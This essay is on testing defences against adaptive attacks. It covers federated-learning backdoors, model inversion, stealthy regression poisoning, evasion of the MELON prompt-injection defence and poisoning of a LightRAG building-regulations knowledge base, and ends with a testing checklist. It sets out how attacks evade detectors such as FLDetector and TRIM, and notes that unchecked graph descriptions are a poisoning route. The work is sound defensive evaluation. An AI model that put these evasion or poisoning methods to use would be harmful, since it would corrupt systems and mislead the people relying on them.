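Let $K$ stand for what the attacker can see and $B$ for the budget, which covers accounts or clients, attempts, rounds of updating and computing time. Let $\Pi(K,B)$ be all the attack policies that fit within these limits. The quantity of interest is again the highest success rate that any of them achieves:

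$$V(K,B) = \max_{\pi \in \Pi(K,B)} \text{ASR}(\pi)$$

where one attempt means a complete attack that may use the whole budget. An experiment can try only some of these policies, $\pi_1$ to $\pi_m$, so it finds

$$\max_{1 \le i \le m} \text{ASR}(\pi_i) \;\le\; V(K,B)$$

The most damage caused by any attack in a test is only a lower bound on the most damage an attacker could cause. Trying another attack can raise that bound, but the maximum stays the same however many attacks fail. Kloft and Laskov could calculate the maximum for their anomaly detector, but nobody can do so for most systems. Nasr and colleagues conclude that an experiment can at best fail to show that a defence is broken.

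The inequality holds for true success rates, but a measured rate also depends on luck. Suppose 20 attacks each have a true success rate of 5%, and the tester tries each one on 100 cases. The chance that at least one scores 9% or more is 73%. The tester should therefore run the most successful attack again on new cases and report the rate from the second run.

The formula also provides a check on the experiment. An attacker can always ignore extra information, so if $K'$ includes everything in $K$, then

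$$V(K,B) \le V(K',B)$$

If the better-informed attacker does worse in the experiment, and chance can't explain the difference, the search for that attacker's best policy has failed.

### Setting the limits

The threat model should include denial of service as a possible goal, since some attackers only want the system to refuse honest users' work. It should also limit the attacker's access and resources, but not how cleverly the attacker uses them.

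In research on federated backdoors, Dao and colleagues found that different papers set these limits in incompatible ways. Some let the attacker take part in a single round, others in every tenth round or so, and others in every round for a while. Some gave all the malicious clients the same data, which made attacks designed to last longer look more effective than they were when each client had its own data. Published success rates are therefore weak evidence of which of two such attacks is stronger.

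Their benchmark, BackFed, fixes these choices and gives each malicious client different data. The server first runs each defence without attackers (for 300 rounds on small colour photographs), so that the attack starts on a model in the state the defence normally produces.

Fixing the test conditions makes results comparable, but it doesn't make the attacker adapt to the defence. The attacker in the BackFed benchmark doesn't know the server's aggregation rule, so a defence that does well there still needs to be tested against an attacker who knows the rule.

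The data and the training method can affect a result as much as the attacker does. *Decoding FL Defenses* surveys 50 papers, identifies six common weaknesses, and measures their effects on three defences. The table gives an example of each weakness.

| Weakness in the test | Share of papers | Example of its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Only MNIST, an easy set of handwritten digits | about 30% | With a trimmed mean and 20% malicious clients, Fang's attack lowered accuracy by less than 1 point on MNIST and by up to 50 on colour photographs |
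| Clients with similar data | about 50% | On pictures of clothing, accuracy under the same attack was 80% when clients differed mildly and 59% when they differed strongly |
| A slow training algorithm | about 40% | On MNIST, an attack cost 15 points over 2,000 rounds of the slow algorithm and 2 points over 50 rounds of a faster one |
| No test with a large population of devices | about 76% | With 300,000 clients, the attack had no effect on a plain average when fewer than 2% were malicious |
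| Simple attacks, such as random noise | about 40% | An attack designed for one detector, FLDetector, usually evaded it |
| No separate results for individual clients | about 96% | Under attack, the shared model's accuracy was 66%, but most clients had less |

Most of these weaknesses make a defence look safer than it is, but the slow algorithm in the third row makes the attack look more harmful than it would be in a well-run system. Small tests can exaggerate the harm by allowing an unrealistic share of attackers, but they can also make defences such as FLDetector look better than they are. FLDetector needs a history of each client's updates, which it can't build in a large system where the server seldom picks the same phone twice.

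Overall accuracy can hide damage even when clients do not differ. In one experiment, a collection of photographs contained ten times as many examples of one class as of any other. Under attack, the model reached 48% accuracy overall, compared with 43% on a balanced collection, because the attack mostly spared the large class. Its average accuracy across the ten classes was only 27%.

### The fixed baseline

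The tester should first run a fixed attack with and without the defence. If the attack fails on the undefended system, its failure on the defended one is not evidence that the defence works.

This run can also expose programming errors. Dao and colleagues found several in published code, which mostly favoured the attacker. Most backdoor attacks added the trigger after the program had prepared the image for the model, a stage that a real attacker can't reach. The code for one attack, A3FL, allowed pixel values outside the possible range, and correcting this weakened the attack considerably. The code for another, 3DFed, included a faulty copy of the DeepSight defence that was much worse than the original at detecting malicious updates.

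Testers also need to compare the defence with a simple alternative. FedRecover repairs a poisoned model after the operator has identified the attackers, and saves effort by estimating most of the honest clients' updates from old ones. *Decoding FL Defenses* compares it with discarding the model and training a new one without the attackers. On a handwriting task, FedRecover restored accuracy to about 76% when it used real client updates in only 20% of rounds, while a new model trained with the same number of real updates reached about 80%. Comparing FedRecover only with the unrepaired model would not have shown that retraining gave higher accuracy.

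### Searching for a stronger attack

The search for attacks should start only after the designers have finished the defence, and start again if they change it. It should target the whole system as an operator would run it.

FLDetector predicts each client's next update from earlier ones and removes clients whose updates don't match the prediction. The attack in *Decoding FL Defenses* adjusts each malicious update until it is close to the prediction. FLDetector missed every malicious client in 20 of 32 combinations of dataset, training algorithm and share of attackers, and caught them all in two.

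Eight of those 20 failures came from a handwriting dataset on which FLDetector had missed every attacker even when attackers did not adapt, so they do not show whether adapting helps. The results for MNIST and pictures of clothing are better evidence, because FLDetector had caught every non-adapting attacker on those datasets. On MNIST with the slow algorithm, FLDetector missed at least 80% of the malicious clients and removed 39% to 48% of the honest ones, so the attack also damaged the service.

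An attack can become much stronger without a new idea. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (Smith, Torp and Breuer, 2026) studies attacks that reconstruct recognisable faces from a model trained on photographs of people. These attacks target privacy rather than an update channel, but researchers had tested defences against them in the same way, using one attack with its published settings. Smith and colleagues replaced the formula the attack minimises and multiplied its learning rate by ten. On one dataset, the share of successful reconstructions rose by a factor of 1.16 to 6.59, depending on the defence.

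The ranking of the defences changed too. Under the standard attack, 10.5% of reconstructions succeeded against a defence called NegLS and 15.1% against another, TL-DMI. Under the strongest of the three attack versions tested, the rates were 69.2% for NegLS and 45.9% for TL-DMI. An operator choosing between them based on the standard attack would have picked NegLS, which leaked more under the stronger one.

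Tests should therefore at least search over settings, as Hossain and colleagues did in TamperBench. Nasr and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, evolutionary search and an online contest with more than 500 participants. On a selection of defences and tasks, their automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the contestants together succeeded every time. The comparison favours the people, because one success by any of them was enough. But a real defence may also face many attackers, and the result shows that a failed automated search is weak evidence of security.

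The tester must also check how attacks are scored. Smith and colleagues had two classifiers judge whether the same reconstructed faces were recognisable. For one model, the first classifier accepted 43% of them and the second, trained to rely on more visible features, accepted 90%. Nasr and colleagues warn that an attack can fool an automated judge without achieving anything harmful, and they checked their successful attacks by hand.

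### Changing what the attacker can see

The next step is to repeat the search with different kinds of access. Four conditions cover most update channels.

- **Nothing.** The attacker prepares every submission in advance.
- **Outputs.** The attacker sees how the system responds and can revise the next attempt.
- **Weights.** The attacker reads the current model, as a federated client or someone with a downloaded copy can.
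- **Defence code.** The attacker knows the defence's rules and settings.

An attacker can have one of these kinds of access without another. A federated client can read the weights without knowing the server's rule, and a user of a hosted agent may know the defence from a published paper without seeing any weights. The tester should vary one kind of access at a time, as Li and colleagues varied one part of the attack at a time, and keep the budget the same.

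Nasr and colleagues tested MELON, a defence against prompt injection, using attacks made with and without knowledge of its design. MELON runs an agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent uses the same tools again. A search program succeeded in 76% of cases without any knowledge of this design and in 95% when it also had the paper and the code, so hiding the design would have protected very little.

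An attacker can do well without knowing the defence because many defences rely on the same assumption. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, tested this on models that predict a number, such as a house price or the interest rate on a loan. Their attacker knows the training data and the model but not which defence the operator uses. It chooses a set $P$ of poisoned examples to solve

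$$\max_{P}\; \alpha\, L(w_P) - (1-\alpha)\, R(P)$$

Here $w_P$ is the model trained on the honest data and $P$, $L$ is its error on a separate set of honest examples, and $R$ is the risk of detection. The attacker cares only about damage when $\alpha = 1$ and mostly about stealth when $\alpha$ is small.

The definition of $R$ doesn't refer to any particular defence. For a single example at a distance $r$ from the prediction of a model trained on clean data, it is proportional to

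$$(r-\sigma)^2 (r+\sigma)^2$$

where $\sigma$ is the typical error on honest data. The risk is zero when the poisoned example misses the prediction by exactly $\sigma$, in either direction. Many honest examples miss it by about as much.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tried this attack on three defences that reject or give less weight to examples with unusual errors or gradients. One of them, TRIM, repeatedly retrains the model on the examples it fits best. Once the poisoned examples have pulled the model towards them, TRIM may keep them and throw out honest ones. When the attack put most weight on stealth, the model had a larger error with most of the defences than with no defence.

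The stealthy attack did less damage to an undefended model than the openly destructive version, and the comparison with no defence uses the stealthy attack on both sides, so the result doesn't mean that the stealthy attack did the most harm. The attacker also knew all the training data, which few outsiders would. But the experiment shows why a test needs to include an attacker who doesn't know the defence. If an attack built specially for TRIM did worse than this general one, the comparison would show that it was badly built, because a better-informed attacker should do at least as well.

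### Following the system through its updates

A system that keeps learning can become more or less vulnerable over time, so the test has to cover many rounds of updates. BackFed continues for 300 rounds after the attackers stop and counts the rounds in which the backdoor still works on more than half of triggered inputs. When the system took a plain average of users' updates and the attackers used a fixed trigger on photographs, the backdoor lasted for 263 rounds.

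The result depends partly on how quickly the system learns. Dao and colleagues varied the server's learning rate, which determines how far each round's average update moves the shared model. At a high rate, the backdoor formed quickly and faded quickly once only honest clients were left, while at a low rate it formed slowly and lasted longer. A test that stopped when the attack stopped would make the slower system look safer than it was.

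The measured success of an attack also depends on which rounds are reported. Under the aggregation rule RLR, the same backdoor worked on an average of 11.3% of triggered photographs over the last 30 rounds of the attack, but in at least one round it worked on all of them. A model that had broken down and put every photograph in the same class would also score 100%, so the tester needs the model's accuracy on clean photographs from the same round.

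When the defence learns, the attacker should get another turn after every update. The budget should include the number of turns each side gets and the time between them.

### When an adaptive attack fails

An adaptive attack can fail because the defence is strong or because the attack is badly designed. Yingyan He's master's thesis, *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (2026), reports an experiment in which additional checks helped to distinguish between these causes.

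LightRAG is a program that answers questions from a collection of documents. It stores passages of text, along with a graph of things and relations that a language model extracts from them. The experiment used official guidance on building regulations in the UK. An attacker who could add documents tried to make the system give wrong values, such as too narrow a width for an escape stair.

The defence had three layers. The first ranked passages from documents outside an official list too low to reach the model. The second removed links in the graph that contradicted a table of correct values. The third checked each sentence of the answer against the evidence it cited, and withdrew the answer if it couldn't confirm a sentence.

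The thesis compares a fixed attack with three adaptive ones, each designed to evade one of the defence's three layers. All four attacks targeted the same 72 questions, with three attempts at each, but the adaptive attacks could not produce poisoned documents for some of the questions. The table shows how many answers gave the attacker's value with no defence and with all three layers on. It also shows how many answers the system did not withdraw when only the third layer was on.

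| Attack | Successes, no defence | Successes, all layers | Answers not withdrawn, third layer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 34 of 216 | 0 | 5 of 213 |
| Designed to evade the first layer | 26 of 213 | 0 | 18 of 213 |
| Designed to evade the second layer | 1 of 96 | 0 | 10 of 96 |
| Designed to evade the third layer | 19 of 213 | 0 | 17 of 213 |

The thesis treats this comparison as uninformative. The zeros in the third column do not prove that the defence withstands adaptive attacks, because the second column shows that every adaptive attack was weaker than the fixed one even when there was no defence to evade. The attack on the second layer produced documents for only 32 of the 72 questions. With all layers on, the first layer also kept all the attacker's passages from reaching the model, so the third layer was never tested against them.

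The last column comes from a follow-up experiment that tested the third layer by itself. The attack designed for that layer raised the number of answers that got through from 5 to 17. The first layer was switched off, but the attack designed for it raised the number to 18. That attack served as a negative control, a condition in which the supposed cause (here, adaptation to the third layer) is absent. Since the number rose just as much in the control, the rise can't be attributed to adaptation. The attack designed for the third layer also didn't get the attacker's value into a majority of the three answers to any question.

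All three adaptive attacks also missed a more promising target, the short descriptions that the language model writes when it builds the graph. These describe what the model finds in the documents, including poisoned ones, and none of the layers checks them. With only the first layer on, the fixed attack succeeded five times although the answers cited none of its passages. In two similar cases from a later run, Yingyan He traced the false claim to the descriptions. An attacker who read the code with this in mind could have written documents to get false values into the descriptions.

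The experiment had only 72 questions, so an adaptive attack had to succeed on at least five more than the fixed one for the difference to be statistically significant. Restarting the system could change the outcome on eight questions, so the thesis compares attacks from the same batch where a restart might distort the result. Every report of a failed adaptive attack should give the smallest improvement the test could have detected.

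### Reporting the result beside benign utility

The thesis also reports how the defence affected accuracy for honest users. The next table shows results for the fixed attack with different layers of the defence switched on. The last column gives the share of questions without poison that the system answered correctly.

| Layers on | Attack success | Poisoned questions refused | Honest questions answered correctly |
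|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0% | 89.7% |
| First | 2.3% | 0% | 92.3% |
| Third | 4.6% | 72.2% | 15.4% |
| First and third | 0% | 76.9% | 32.1% |

A ranking by attack success would put the system in the last row at the top, although it answers wrongly or refuses more than two thirds of honest questions. The first layer alone is the better choice for anyone who needs the answers.

Even the 92.3% leaves out part of benign utility, because every honest document in that test was already on the official list. In another experiment, the thesis tested a genuine amendment to the regulations that was not on the list. The system still answered 17 of 20 questions about the amendment correctly, compared with 3 when the amendment was missing, largely because the amendment's content reached the model through the unchecked descriptions, as the poison had. If the operator closed that route, the system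 would probably stop learning from honest documents until someone added them to the list. A test of an update channel should therefore measure how many legitimate updates the system accepts and uses, as well as how well it handles tasks that need no update.

A success rate of zero also needs an error margin. Suppose an attack fails in 100 independent attempts. If its true success rate were $p$, the chance of this would be $(1-p)^{100}$. Setting that equal to 5% gives

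$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 0.03$$

If about 100 independent attempts at an attack all fail, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that the attack's true success rate is no higher than about 3%. At that rate, an attacker who made 50 independent attempts would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the tester would need about 3,000 attempts without a success.

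The attempts must also be independent. A hundred rewordings of the same false note may all fail for the same reason. In federated learning, testing 10,000 triggered photographs on one finished model measures that model precisely, but another training run with a different selection of clients might produce a different result. If the defence kept the backdoor out in five independent runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on the attack's success rate would be 45%. When an attacker learns from earlier tries, the tester should count the whole attack, including its failed tries, as one attempt.

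These limits apply to a single attack policy. After 100 failures, the tester can say that this policy rarely works, but another within the same threat model might succeed nine times in ten. More repetitions only make the estimate for one policy more precise, so the tester has to search for better policies to get closer to $V(K,B)$. A fair report of the example would read: "This attack, with access to the weights and 500 queries per attempt, never succeeded in 100 independent attempts (95% upper limit 3%)." It would then give the results of the other attacks and the defence's effect on honest users.

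### A short checklist

1. State the attacker's goals, what the attacker can see, and the budget for each complete attack.
2. Use realistic data, and check that every attack works on the undefended system.
3. Compare the defence with a simple alternative, such as retraining.
4. Finish the defence before the attacker starts to search, and allow another search after any change.
5. Vary one kind of access at a time. Look for a flaw in the attack if more access makes it weaker.
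6. Use negative controls to find out whether a gain really comes from adapting to the defence.
7. Keep testing through further updates and after the attack has ended.
8. Repeat the worst attack on new cases and check a sample of the scores by hand.
9. Report that attack's success rate with its error margin, next to accuracy, refusals and the share of honest updates that the system accepts.
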